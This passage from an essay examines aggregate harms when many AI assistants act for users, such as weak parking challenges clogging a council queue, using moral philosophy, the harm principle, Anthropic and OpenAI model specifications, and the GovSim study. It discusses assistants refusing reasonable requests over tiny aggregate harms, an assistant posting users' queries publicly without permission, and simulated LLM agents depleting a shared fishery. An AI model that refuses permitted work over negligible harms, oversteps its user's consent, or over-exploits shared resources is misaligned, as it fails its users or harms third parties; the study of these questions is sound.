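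Agents could also add to forums. After fixing the heating controller, Ruth's assistant could offer to post the fault and the solution, without her personal details. She would not have spent £3 worth of time just to help strangers, but she might well press a button to approve the post. The post could also be more useful than an ordinary AI answer, because the assistant could record the software version and confirm that the fix worked.

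The forum would still need a way to check such posts, and a site that bans AI-generated answers would probably reject them. If 10,000 assistants each posted the same fix, they would bury the forum in duplicates. Each assistant would have to search first and, if a thread already existed, only confirm that the fix worked on its user's controller. People also ask assistants about things they would never put in public, so an assistant that posted without permission would no longer be serving its user.

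Open-source projects could benefit in a similar way. An agent that has just built something with a free component could tell its user that the project behind it needs money and offer to make a donation. The invented project above is £700 a month short, so if one in ten of its 20,000 users agreed, each would need to give 35p a month.

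## Whether one person's act can be wrong when only the total does harm

A user who declines to give the 35p can say that the project will survive or close whatever she does. Ruth could make a similar argument about a weak parking challenge. Suppose she is fined again, for stopping on a clearly marked yellow line, and her assistant warns her that she has a 2% chance of getting the fine cancelled. On a £70 fine, that chance is worth £1.40 and filing costs 12p, so she tells the assistant to go ahead. If drivers are waiting weeks for an answer this month, they would have waited weeks without her challenge.

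Philosophers have argued about this excuse for some fifty years, mostly with examples about pollution, voting and meat. It matters here because ten thousand users could each offer it, and if it is a good excuse, the queue can double without anyone doing anything wrong.

### What makes a harm accumulative

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher who developed Mill's principle in *Harm to Others* (1984), defined an accumulative harm as a harm to someone that many people's actions bring about together, when no single person's action is enough to cause it (Kernohan 1995, *Rights against Polluters*). For example, the exhaust of many cars can make the air unhealthy, even though one car's exhaust makes nobody ill.

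One way to tell an accumulative harm from other harms is to imagine that nobody else does the same thing. A man who throws a bottle into his neighbour's garden does a small harm even if nobody else litters. A woman who drives home half asleep creates a small risk of a large harm even if every other driver is careful. But if Ruth's challenge were the only one that month, it would take some staff time and delay nobody.

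The definition does not settle what effect her challenge has when the others carry on. It may add a little to many people's wait, or it may have a small chance of adding a lot. Some philosophers think that in certain cases an act like hers does neither, and most of the dispute is about those cases. They are also a problem for anyone who defines harm as the violation of a right. Kernohan argues that rights can deal with a single polluter, but that the leading theories of rights fail when pollution accumulates from many sources.

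### The argument from no difference

Ruth's excuse has three premises:

1. The harm will occur whether or not she files.
2. An act that makes no difference to whether a harm occurs harms no one.
3. An honest act that harms no one is not wrong.

It follows that she does nothing wrong by filing. Gunnemyr (2021) describes a weaker version of the argument in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, which concludes only that the outcome gives her no reason to refrain, though she might have a reason of another kind. Nefsky warns in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that if nobody can find the mistake in this kind of argument, morality will have no force in many cases where it should.

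For a queue, the first premise is often false. Without Ruth, the queue would still exist but would be shorter. By the formula for the council's queue, when 95 challenges arrive each day, one more adds a total of 3.8 days to other people's waiting. Nobody notices, because the delay is spread across so many people.

Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) started much of this debate, attacked the second premise. According to Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Parfit relied mainly on cases where people do more than enough to cause a harm. If two gunmen shoot a man at once and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman made a difference to whether he died. The second premise implies that neither harmed him, which is absurd. The example refutes the premise as a general rule, but it doesn't show that Ruth harms anyone, because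 each gunman meant to kill and each shot was enough by itself.

The third premise leaves out fairness. A passenger who slips past the barrier on the underground costs the system almost nothing, but he can ride only because others pay. Similarly, Ruth might get a quick answer to her weak challenge only because most drivers don't send weak ones. Nefsky doubts that fairness alone can solve the problem. If withholding her challenge would do nothing at all to shorten the queue, it is hard to see why that should count as Ruth's fair share of keeping it short.

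### Parfit's torturers

Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each used to inflict severe pain on one victim. Now each presses a button that very slightly increases the current to all thousand victims, who end up in the same pain as before. In Parfit's words, "none of the torturers makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse" (quoted in Sanchez 2014, *Harrassment, Racism, & “Harmless Torturers”*).

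Hardly anyone thinks that reorganising made the torturers innocent. Parfit gave two explanations of why they still act wrongly. The simpler one is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand victims, which is as much in total as he inflicted before. The second, for people who deny that pain can worsen unnoticeably, is that an act that harms no one may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

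Nefsky objects that this leaves open which acts belong to the set. A torturer can say that the victims would feel the same if he had not pressed his button, so his press is not one of those that hurt them. Parfit had written further principles to settle this, but he conceded in 1986 that they left out the acts he wanted to condemn. In a draft titled *What We Together Do* (1988), he gave up the appeal to sets. He wrote that "the mistake was mine", after having accused other people of a mistake in ignoring what we together do.

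Christopher Kutz, whose view Nefsky also discusses, answers the question of membership by saying that people share in a collective act if they intend to do their part in it. If two friends go on a picnic and one of them ruins a flower bed with the blanket, the other owes the gardener an apology too, even though he was fetching the drinks at the time. This account would cover people who join a campaign to swamp a council with objections, but not Ruth, who shares no project with the other drivers and would be glad if they all gave up driving.

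Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren drop the intention requirement. On their view, a person takes part in a group harm by adding to whatever causes it, such as the pile of challenges, when enough other people add to it too. They also count groups that might have existed but don't. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, replies that this would give someone a reason not to walk down a quiet street, because there would be a crush if the whole city did the same. She thinks they can avoid this by counting only groups that might actually form. They would still have to explain why adding to a pile matters morally if the addition changes nothing that anyone cares about.

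### One chance in 500

Shelly Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. The no-difference argument threatens this view in particular, because a consequentialist cannot condemn an act that has no bad results. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan answers that in most of these cases a few acts make a large difference, and nobody knows in advance which ones. For example, a butcher may order another 25 chickens only when he has sold 25. A shopper then has one chance in 25 of triggering an order, so her purchase adds one chicken on average.

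The same sum works for a council. Suppose that every 500th challenge forces it to move staff, and that this delays 500 people by a day. Most challenges delay nobody, but the average delay per challenge is

1/500 × 500 people × 1 day = 1 person-day.

The answer would be the same if every 50th challenge caused a delay that affected 50 people. So Ruth doesn't need to know how many challenges it takes to cause a delay, as long as the harm from each delay grows in proportion to that number.

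Kagan shows that drivers other than the one who files the 500th challenge can be at fault, because a challenge makes a difference whenever the month's final total is a multiple of 500, whatever order the challenges came in. If the total is exactly 1,500, any one of the 1,500 drivers could have prevented the third delay by holding back. If the total is 1,640, no single driver could have, not even the one who filed the 1,500th challenge, because the next challenge would have set off the delay instead. If Ruth has no idea what the total will be, the chance that it will be a multiple of 500 is still one in 500.

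Filing is worth £1.28 to Ruth, after the 12p. On Kagan's view she should not file if a day's delay costs another driver more than that. (A strict accounting would put less than £1.28 on her side, because the council loses whatever she wins.)

Kagan's sum counts only the chance that an act makes a difference. He rejects dividing the total harm equally among everyone who took part, using one of Parfit's examples. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Equal shares credit each person with five lives, so the fifth could justify staying with the group instead of saving one life somewhere else, although she added nothing by staying. Kagan also applies his view to a shopper who knows that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day. She knows that her purchase will bring the total to 67 and trigger nothing, so he has no objection to it unless it encourages other people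 to buy chicken.

### Slack between the act and the harm

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often know enough about a system to reject the one-in-500 assumption. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. The chance that he sells exactly 18,001 is tiny, so one more sale has almost no expected effect on how many he prints, whereas Kagan's reasoning seems to imply that each sale causes about one more T-shirt to be printed on average.

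A council could have the same kind of slack. Suppose it copes easily until a month's challenges reach 5,000, when everyone who filed waits an extra day. At that point, the average delay per challenge is again one person-day. But the usual total is around 4,000, and in 19 months out of 20 it falls between 3,600 and 4,400. If the totals follow a bell curve, the chance that Ruth's challenge brings the total to 5,000 is about one in 130 million. Multiplied by the 5,000 person-days of delay that would result, this gives an expected delay of about three seconds in total for everyone who filed.

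The result is very different in a busier town, where the usual total is about 5,000 with the same spread. Ruth then has roughly one chance in 500 of causing the delay, which would affect 5,000 people. The expected delay is ten person-days, ten times the average. Budolfson uses the distance to the tipping point only to show that an act may matter less than the average suggests, but each act matters more when the system is close to its tipping point.

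How much slack real systems have is an empirical question. Budolfson points out that shops sell unsold meat for dog food, and that many ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford to, with little regard for small changes in price. He argues that these buffers need not be large as long as they are reliable. The US federal courts may have had a buffer too. If that buffer was the attention judges gave each document, it only moved the harm to where the courts' records don't show it.

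Budolfson thinks that a person sometimes ought to cooperate even when there is slack and her act will almost certainly change nothing. But he denies that the expected results of her act can explain why.

### Harms that may have no trigger

Kagan's reply also assumes that some act makes a difference. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), by the philosopher Richard Chappell, describes a survey article in which Nefsky separates acts with a tiny chance of mattering, such as votes, from acts that could make at most a tiny difference. The torturers' acts are of the second kind. If no single button press changes how a victim feels, no torturer has any chance of triggering a change.

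Kagan claims that such a case is impossible. If we asked a victim at each setting of the machine whether he was in pain, he would say no at zero and yes at a thousand. His answer must change somewhere in between, so at least one setting must feel different from the one before. The change could be very slight. For example, he might report mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of 10.

In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky denied that pain must get worse at some particular setting just because the victim's answers must change somewhere. A pile of sand becomes a heap without any one grain making it a heap, and pain might increase in the same way. Chappell, in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), thinks such examples are always misdescribed. Either many acts each make a very small difference or a few acts make a large one, and the expected harm is much the same either way. According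 to *Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, there may be no fact about whether one contribution to such a harm plays any causal role.

A delay is different because a clock can measure it, but some of the other harms from many requests may be like this. An officer who reads 50 machine-written letters a day may slowly lose patience with the people who send them, and there may be no single letter after which he cares less. Employers might lose trust in cover letters in a similar way. Kagan could answer that the officer must at some point skim a letter he would otherwise have read. This seems right about what matters most to the drivers, since an officer either sees the tree in Ruth's first set of photographs or misses it.

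Nefsky's own solution separates helping from making a difference. In Parfit's *Drops of Water*, ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man one more drop, which none of them would feel. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that adding a pint can still help, because it can make progress toward relieving their thirst. But an act can play a causal part without making such progress. For example, another pint is superfluous once the men have drunk all they want.

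*How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) argues, roughly, that your act can help bring about a good result if, when you act, that result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act the same way. Ruth can apply this test without knowing her chance of being decisive. If the queue might become too long partly because too few people hold back weak challenges, she could help by holding back hers.

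*What Is the Point of Helping?* raises the obvious question of why Ruth should give up her pint if the men will feel the same with or without it. Nefsky replies that other explanations do worse. If the reason to give were to express solidarity with the thirsty men, Ruth could hold up a banner and keep her water. Similarly, she could post a kind message about overworked council staff and file her challenge anyway. Nefsky's account explains why holding back would be better than posting the message. But unlike Kagan's, it doesn't yield a figure to compare with £1.28, so it is less useful for deciding which challenges are worth the trouble they cause.

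### A drive on a Sunday afternoon

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005) is the best-known defence of the individual. He asks whether it is wrong to drive a car that uses a lot of petrol on a sunny Sunday, just for fun. He accepts that climate change is serious, that people are causing it and that governments ought to act. But he tests many moral principles and finds none that shows the drive to be wrong.

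Sinnott-Armstrong's main argument is that a Sunday drive is neither enough to cause any flood or heatwave nor needed for one. We do sometimes blame people whose contribution was unnecessary, such as five people who push an occupied car off a cliff when three would have been enough. He thinks we do so because their act is unusual or because they mean to do harm, and neither is true of a Sunday drive. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood anyway. He thinks the driver's real duty is to press the government for better rules.

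Ruth could adopt this defence almost word for word. She is using the council's own form, she doesn't want to delay anyone, and she could write to her councillor about hiring more staff. But the defence grows stronger as the problem gets worse. When few people had assistants, a driver who filed a nearly hopeless challenge was doing something unusual. Once everyone files them, doing so is no longer unusual, and on this view no one in the queue is individually a cause of it.

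In a later paper with Ewan Kingston, Sinnott-Armstrong argues that dangerous climate change is an emergent effect, one that appears only at a large scale, and that a single car's emissions do not cause it. However, an emergent effect can still depend on one more unit. For example, a cluster of water molecules needs about 275 of them to form ice's crystal structure, so the last molecule can make the difference.

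Some consequentialists partly agree with Sinnott-Armstrong. In *When is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), Chappell thinks it plainly correct to excuse a person who knows that everyone else will certainly cause the harm whatever she does, since the fault lies with the others. The excuse depends on that certainty, which Ruth seldom has.

### One weak challenge at five offices

None of these philosophers discusses parking fines, so the verdicts below are applications of their arguments to Ruth's second challenge.

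| State of the office | What her challenge does | Who objects to it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-empty: it can decide 100 a day and receives 50 | Adds about ten minutes to other people's waiting in total | Nobody |
| Overloaded: it can decide 100 a day and receives 105 | Makes everyone behind her wait about five minutes longer | Everyone except perhaps Sinnott-Armstrong |
| Trouble starts at 5,000 a month, and the usual total is 4,000 | Adds three seconds on average | Kagan, but only if she has no idea of the usual total |
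| Trouble starts at 5,000 a month, and 6,000 have already arrived | Adds nothing to the extra day that everyone already faces | Parfit in 1984, but not in 1988 |
| No delay, but the officer slowly loses patience | Perhaps nothing that anyone could identify | Kagan and Nefsky, for different reasons |

At the half-empty office, even Kagan's sum comes out in Ruth's favour. The staff have time to spare, and she would have to hold back only if a day's delay cost other drivers more than about £60. There is no harmful set for her to belong to and no long queue for her to help prevent.

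The case of the overloaded office is nearly as clear. Her challenge takes a hundredth of a working day, about five minutes, to decide, and everyone who files after her waits that much longer until the backlog clears. If 5,000 more people file before then, she adds 50 working days to their combined wait in return for £1.28. Budolfson's argument does not apply, because the office has no slack to absorb her challenge. Sinnott-Armstrong could still say that five minutes is too little to count as a harm, but he could no longer say that her act makes no difference.

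The disagreements are all in the last three rows, and some are smaller than they look. Kagan and Budolfson differ over what Ruth should assume about the third office when she doesn't know the usual total. They would agree if she learned it, since Kagan accepts that such knowledge can change the answer. In the fourth row, the extra day is already certain before she files, so not filing can no longer help prevent it. Only someone who thinks it wrong in itself to join a harmful set would condemn her for filing.

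Kagan's sum gives a less comfortable result when someone brings a good challenge to the overloaded office. Ruth's first challenge had an 80% chance of winning, so it was worth about £56 to her. It also added a total of 50 days to other people's waits. By this sum, she should have dropped it if a day's delay costs a driver more than about £1.12. A consequentialist can add the value of correcting a wrongful fine and getting the tree trimmed, which might reverse the answer. But the sum gives no separate weight to her entitlement to a decision, which most people would think matters more for her first challenge than for her second.

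Ruth usually doesn't know which of these offices she is dealing with. If the council published the length of its queue, her assistant could find out and hold a weak challenge until a quiet week before the deadline. She would lose nothing by waiting, and the other drivers would hardly be affected. But if ten thousand assistants on the same model all chose that week, it would become busy. Their provider could prevent this by having each one pick its week at random. The provider can't claim, as Ruth can, that its choice makes almost no difference to the queue, because its single setting decides the timing of ten thousand challenges.

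## Whether the harm principle still draws a stable line

It could be wrong of Ruth to file a nearly hopeless challenge without anyone else having the right to stop her. A man who never visits his sick friend behaves badly too, and no law makes him go. The harm principle is about what society may restrict, and four premises show why aggregate effects are awkward for it:

1. Society may restrict an act only if that act harms other people.
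2. One weak parking challenge harms nobody appreciably.
3. Ten thousand weak challenges together harm many people.
4. An assistant answers similar requests alike, so its way of answering is a policy that covers all ten thousand.

If society may restrict only harmful acts, and Ruth's challenge harms nobody, the town must allow it, and the same is true of the other 9,999 challenges. But the assistant's policy of filing them all does harm, so it seems the town may restrict the policy. An assistant that has to refuse weak challenges has to refuse Ruth's, so her request is both protected and open to restriction.

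AI affects Premise 4 more than the other premises. When ten thousand drivers write their own challenges, they make ten thousand decisions, and no one person could change them all. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a model's decisions about how to respond as "more like *policies* than individual choices", because so many people send it messages.

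A rule for assistants also restricts Ruth, even though she could still write the challenge herself. Mill objected to some bans on selling goods because they restrict the buyer, and a ban on cheap help similarly restricts the person who needs it. Someone who would pay £60 to avoid an official form may have no other practical way to contest a fine. The town therefore owes a justification to users as well as providers.

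### Other grounds for limiting a total

One position applies the harm principle to what a single person does but justifies limits on the total on other grounds, so it rejects the word "only" in premise 1. On this view, the town could not treat Ruth as an offender for filing a weak challenge, but it could limit each fine to one challenge and one appeal for the sake of fairness or the general good. Brink's suggestion that the principle might protect only basic liberties, such as conscience and expression, is a version of this view.

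A town can require parking permits without claiming that everyone who parks without one injures somebody. A driver without a permit who parks in an empty residents' bay hurts no one, yet few people see the permits as an attack on liberty.

The drawback is that the harm principle no longer blocks arguments from the general good, which was its main purpose. A council that limits parking challenges because the town would be better off could give the same reason for limiting job applications, and officials can describe almost any restriction as a way of running a service. Protection would then depend on the list of basic liberties, and people would disagree about what belongs on it. Ruth, for example, might include a hearing about a fine.

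### Preventing harm and dividing up a safe total

In *Liberty and Harm to Others* (1979), the philosopher David Lyons argued that Mill's principle permits rules that prevent harm, even if the conduct they restrict causes none. Preventing harm can then remain the only justification for interference. D. G. Brown had read Mill as permitting interference only with conduct that itself causes harm. On that reading, Mill was inconsistent in letting courts compel witnesses, because a witness who stays at home did not injure the victim. Lyons could accept the rule, since courts that hear witnesses prevent much harm. Mill's wording supports Lyons, because it requires that the purpose of using power over someone be "to prevent harm to others".

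Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, argue that people who discuss "the harm principle" switch between at least two different principles. *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition* examines two candidates for the criminal law: that it is wrong to criminalise harmless conduct, and that it is wrong to criminalise conduct if doing so does not prevent harm.

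These two candidates give different results for Ruth's weak challenge, which does no appreciable harm, although a limit on everyone would prevent a long queue. They also differ, in the opposite direction, on the invented security reports that people sent to curl, which did harm that banning the senders did little to prevent. The paper concludes that neither candidate is a valid principle, though each is partly true.

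If preventing harm were enough to justify a law, the harm principle would permit too much. A nightly curfew would prevent some burglaries by confining thousands of people who would never commit one. Feinberg also treats preventing harm as a good reason for a criminal law, in the version of the principle quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, but he had a more precise proposal for accumulative harms. In *Harm to Others*, he argued that a legislature has to decide how much exhaust the air can take and allot permitted shares of that amount, because it cannot sensibly ask whether one car's exhaust is harmful in itself. A driver then does wrong by exceeding her share, whether or not anyone could trace an illness to her car.

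Suppose Ruth's council fines 10,000 drivers a year and can decide 100 challenges on each of its 250 working days. If every driver's assistant files three challenges, 120 arrive each day and the backlog keeps growing. If each driver may file only two, 80 arrive and decisions stay quick. Under that limit, a third challenge from Ruth would be wrong because it exceeds her share of what the office can handle, even though it alone would add only 0.2 days to everyone else's combined waiting time.

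The harm principle doesn't settle how large each share should be, and Feinberg accepted that lawmakers need other principles, such as fairness, to divide the total. Equal shares would give the driver whose sign was hidden no more than the driver on the yellow line. They would also stop someone who finds a decisive photograph after her second refusal from trying again, unless the council kept some capacity for such cases. Until the council sets shares, nobody can exceed one, so Feinberg's proposal would let the town set limits but offers little guidance on a challenge that Ruth files today.

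### Treating a lost place as a harm

Frank rejects premise 2 because he counts the losses from arms races as harm to others. His example in *The Darwin Economy* (2011) is bull elk, whose large antlers help them beat rivals for mates but slow them down among trees when wolves chase them. Like Schelling's hockey players, the bulls would have reason to vote for a limit, such as halving every pair of antlers.

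His argument applies to the hundred job seekers who each send ten applications and get 1% of the interviews. If Ruth sends 20 instead, her share rises to about 1.98%. Each of the other 99 loses about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice. Together they lose exactly what she gains, and Premise 2 looked true only because that loss was divided among so many people.

An obvious objection to Frank's view is that it makes every success a harm to somebody. Frank can reply that benefits may outweigh a harm. A student who learns more medicine lowers a rival's class rank but also becomes a better doctor. He also generally prefers taxes to bans, because a tax lets the people who most value an activity continue it. A town that adopted Frank's view would therefore have to consider what a contest produces besides a ranking.

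Job applicants also differ from one another more than elk do. Applicants who write well have more reason to vote against letter-writing assistants than those who write badly, so a vote might show only which group was larger.

### When every side can claim harm

Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, argues that the principle no longer settles this kind of dispute. His article opens with the November 1998 votes in several Chicago neighbourhoods to close their bars and liquor shops. Earlier temperance campaigners had relied heavily on moral arguments, but supporters of these closures could point to crime and disorder around the bars. Harcourt finds the same change in debates about prostitution, pornography and drug use. Once both sides can show some harm, people have to compare the harms, and Mill's principle gives them no method for that.

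The "broken windows" theory of crime, which holds that unchecked minor disorder leads to serious crime, contributed to this change. James Q. Wilson and George Kelling, who proposed it in 1982, wrote that arresting one drunk who has hurt nobody seems unjust, but that ignoring twenty may destroy a community. This is the step from premise 2 to premise 3, and police forces used the theory to justify arrests for very minor offences. That precedent is a reason to be wary of restricting Ruth because of what ten thousand drivers do.

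Everyone affected by Ruth's weak challenge can claim some harm. Filing it delays other drivers and costs taxpayers money, while blocking it denies her a 2% chance of saving £70. If harm is this easy to find, premise 2 fails for almost any act, and premise 1 no longer rules anything out.

The harm principle may not end many arguments, but it still rules out some reasons and affects what each side has to prove. A neighbour who thinks it undignified to let a machine write to the council, or bad for Ruth's own writing, has not alleged harm to anyone else. He could change his complaint, as Harcourt would predict, and say that machine-written comments leave the council less well informed. But evidence can test that claim, and Harcourt himself went on to dispute the evidence for broken windows policing.

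### The same challenge in a quiet month and a busy one

Suppose a day's delay costs another driver £1. Ruth's weak challenge then costs other people about 2p in total when the council receives 50 challenges a day, and £3.80 when it receives 95. Filing it is worth £1.28 to her, and the cost to others exceeds that at about 92 challenges a day. Her first challenge was worth about £56 to her, and the cost to others exceeds that at about 99 a day. Nobody could tell from the text of either challenge whether it costs others more than it is worth to Ruth.

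This means other people can reduce Ruth's freedom just by using their own. If most drivers get assistants, a driver who writes every challenge by hand may lose the right to file a second one, although she is doing what she has always done. She may also have trouble finding out the current month's limit.

Water law has long dealt with both problems. In England and much of the eastern United States, the traditional rule lets everyone who owns land along a river make reasonable use of the water. Whether a use is reasonable depends on how much water there is and what the other owners need, so filling a pond may be acceptable in a wet spring but not in August. Much of the western United States gives priority to whoever first put the water to use, so in a drought the most recent users lose their supply first. Under either rule, a farmer's supply changes from year to year without any change in the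 rule.

The harm principle can work in the same way. If the town may limit challenges only when a limit would prevent real delay, its answer to Ruth will depend on the queue, but it will apply the same rule however long the queue is. Saying that the line depends on local conditions is a weaker objection than saying that there is no line.

Water law also shows the drawbacks of making a moving line predictable. Under a reasonable-use rule, landowners may not know how much water they can take until a court decides. A priority rule gives more certainty, but it favours whoever came first, and a western user who leaves her water in the river for several years may lose the right to it. That gives her a reason to take water she doesn't need. If the council based next year's shares on this year's challenges, assistants would have the same reason to file more challenges now.

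A gauge can measure a river's level, and the council can count challenges. But nobody has a comparable measure of how much employers still trust cover letters, or how much useful knowledge a forum has lost. People can manage a moving line if they can see where it is. For these slower harms they mostly can't, and this seems a more serious problem for the harm principle than the fact that the line moves.

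### Whether totals leave anything private

The opposite worry is that a harm principle that counts total harm would leave no act protected. When Ruth asked her assistant about the heating controller, she deprived 50 other people of an answer worth £5 to them in total. If ten thousand assistants plan salmon for Friday, the price of salmon goes up. Almost any act does some damage if enough people do it, which is why Mill was alarmed by the temperance campaigner's claim to "social rights".

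Some of these losses matter less than they first seem to. The people searching the forum lost nothing they already had, since Ruth only failed to give them something they had no right to. The fishmonger gains most of what shoppers lose on salmon. The drivers in the queue have a better complaint, because the council owes each of them a decision and an extra challenge delays it. If a town counted as harm only delay or damage to something people already have a claim to, it would not interfere with most of Ruth's conversations with her assistant.

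This test is imperfect, because a legislature can create new claims. Mill thought society could compel people to contribute to common defence, and a country could require users of free software to pay its maintainers. But that duty would need a law that assigned each user a share, and voters could refuse to pass it. How much conduct stays private therefore depends partly on how many such claims people are willing to create.

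Where a limit applies also matters. To enforce a cap at its inbox, the council only has to count the challenges from each driver. A rule that assistants must refuse anything that might add up to harm would require them to judge what every user wants and why, even in conversations that never lead to a request. Both rules might prevent the same delay, but the cap interferes far less with private life.

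### Four requests

None of these writers discussed AI assistants, so the entries below apply their views to cases from earlier examples.

| Request | Harm principle for single acts only | Preventing harm by allotting shares | Lost rank counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a benefit that the user is entitled to | No restriction | No restriction, since the law has set her share | Little to add |
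| Holding three tables until the last hour | A limit on full nights | One table per party on full nights | Little to add |
| Sending a polished cover letter | No restriction | Perhaps a cap on numbers | The strongest case for a limit |
| Taking Pigou's narrow road | A limit needs some other justification | Drivers take turns | Little to add |

The benefit claim is the easiest to defend, even if we compare total gains and losses. Suppose the benefit is £80 a week and the office is as busy as the council with 95 arrivals a day. One more claim adds 3.8 days in total to other people's waits. Even if the office never backdates payments, those people together lose about £43 once, while the new claimant gains £80 every week, so blocking her claim would cause more harm than it prevented.

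Judging the three-table case doesn't require an argument about totals. On a full Saturday, each spare table keeps one party from eating out, so a single user's act does appreciable harm and premise 2 is false. On a Tuesday when 30 parties want 100 tables, every party can hold three and nobody goes without. Restaurants can also make this distinction themselves by asking for a deposit on busy nights, and diners who dislike the terms can go elsewhere.

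The positions disagree most about cover letters. The cover-letter button on Freelancer.com seems to have hurt workers who had not used it, but nobody can ration how polished each worker's letter is. Frank's argument gives the best reason to interfere. Even so, the total loss in Galdin and Silbert's simulation was small, and a ban would mostly return an advantage to people who already wrote well, which is a weak reason to restrict anyone.

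On Pigou's roads, every driver would save time on average if half of them took the narrow road one day and the other half took it the next. Hardly anyone's plan of life depends on which road they take to work, and the positions differ mainly over why the town may organise this rotation.

On Harcourt's view, harm alone doesn't settle any of these cases, because someone loses something in each. But some of the losses are easy to compare. For example, losing two spare options matters less than two other parties losing their dinners.

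### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

If an assistant's way of answering is a policy, its developer has already made many of these decisions. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the constitution directly shapes how Claude behaves, although Claude may not always live up to it. The constitution distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should give weight to, such as its user, from people whose interests it should give weight to, such as third parties. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate to the other side but not represent their interests. When a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, it should act like a contractor who builds what clients want but "won’t violate safety codes that protect others".

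Anthropic asks Claude to weigh factors including how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it affects, and what difference Claude's help makes. For one weak parking challenge, these factors mostly favour filing, since the harm to each person is tiny and Ruth could file it herself. Anthropic also considers it a mistake to refuse a reasonable request because of highly unlikely harms.

It then suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most are probably curious or want to stay safe, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a million would misuse its help.

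Imagining 1,000 users is a way of reasoning about a policy, but the imagined users differ only in their intentions. If 1,000 honest drivers ask for help with weak challenges, none of them means any harm, and the exercise favours helping them all. To notice that the challenges could overwhelm an office, Claude would also have to imagine all 1,000 arriving there in the same week.

Anthropic considers aggregate effects elsewhere in the constitution. It warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so, and it wants to avoid a "homogenization of views". It also asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that people have needed to seize power illegitimately, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A soldier can have good reason to refuse even if the others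 will fire. Anthropic could extend either argument to queues, though a parking challenge is a much smaller matter.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the company's Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. How far this covers a queue depends on whose foresight counts, because the company that runs all the assistants might foresee ten thousand challenges that a single assistant cannot.

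OpenAI has also begun letting users override the principle that an agent should control its side effects, the unintended results of what it does. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that this is now a user-level principle. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can explicitly override user-level principles, but that this one used to be a root-level principle, which users cannot change. Users still cannot override other limits on harm. But if a side effect falls only on strangers, the user has less reason than those strangers to keep the protection.

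An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) listed controlling side effects as one way to reduce harm from errors in carrying out a task, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Ruth's assistant makes no error when it files her challenge. The new edition adds a principle about following relevant social norms, but this helps less here because people have never needed a norm about how many challenges a driver may file. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new edition's added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

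Anthropic compares an AI assistant to a contractor, but Ruth's second challenge has no equivalent of the contractor's safety code. A contractor can look up the code because somebody else has already worked out how much weight a floor can bear. To spare the other drivers, an assistant would need to know how many challenges the council can handle and how many other assistants are about to file, and for most offices nobody has published either figure.

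## Who should restrain agents: the assistant, the platform or the law

The council, the company behind Ruth's assistant and the legislature could each restrain agents, and they would make different mistakes. The council knows how long its queue is. The company knows how many of its own users are about to file challenges, but not how many of its rivals' users are. The legislature knows neither figure and may take years to act, but it can bind every provider at once.

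### Asking what would happen if every agent did the same

An assistant can recognise some harmful requests without data. If every assistant held three restaurant tables on a busy Saturday, most parties would find no table free. Ruth's assistant could work that out, hold only one table and tell her why.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested this kind of reasoning in GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents share a lake for up to 12 months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to that limit, so each agent can safely take 10 tons a month from a full lake. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishing ends. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture or clean water.

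The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, and most models never did. The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a stated amount, there would be less of the resource next month. With this addition, which was based on the question "What if everybody does that?", groups lasted four months longer on average.

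That sentence also gave the agents the safe amount, which many of them could not work out. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) suggests that having this figure mattered. With the sentence, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini lasted 12 months instead of one. GPT-4o survived either way, but each of its agents caught 116 tons over the year with the sentence and 71 without it, because without the figure they fished more cautiously than they needed to. Nobody has given Ruth's assistant an equivalent figure for the council.

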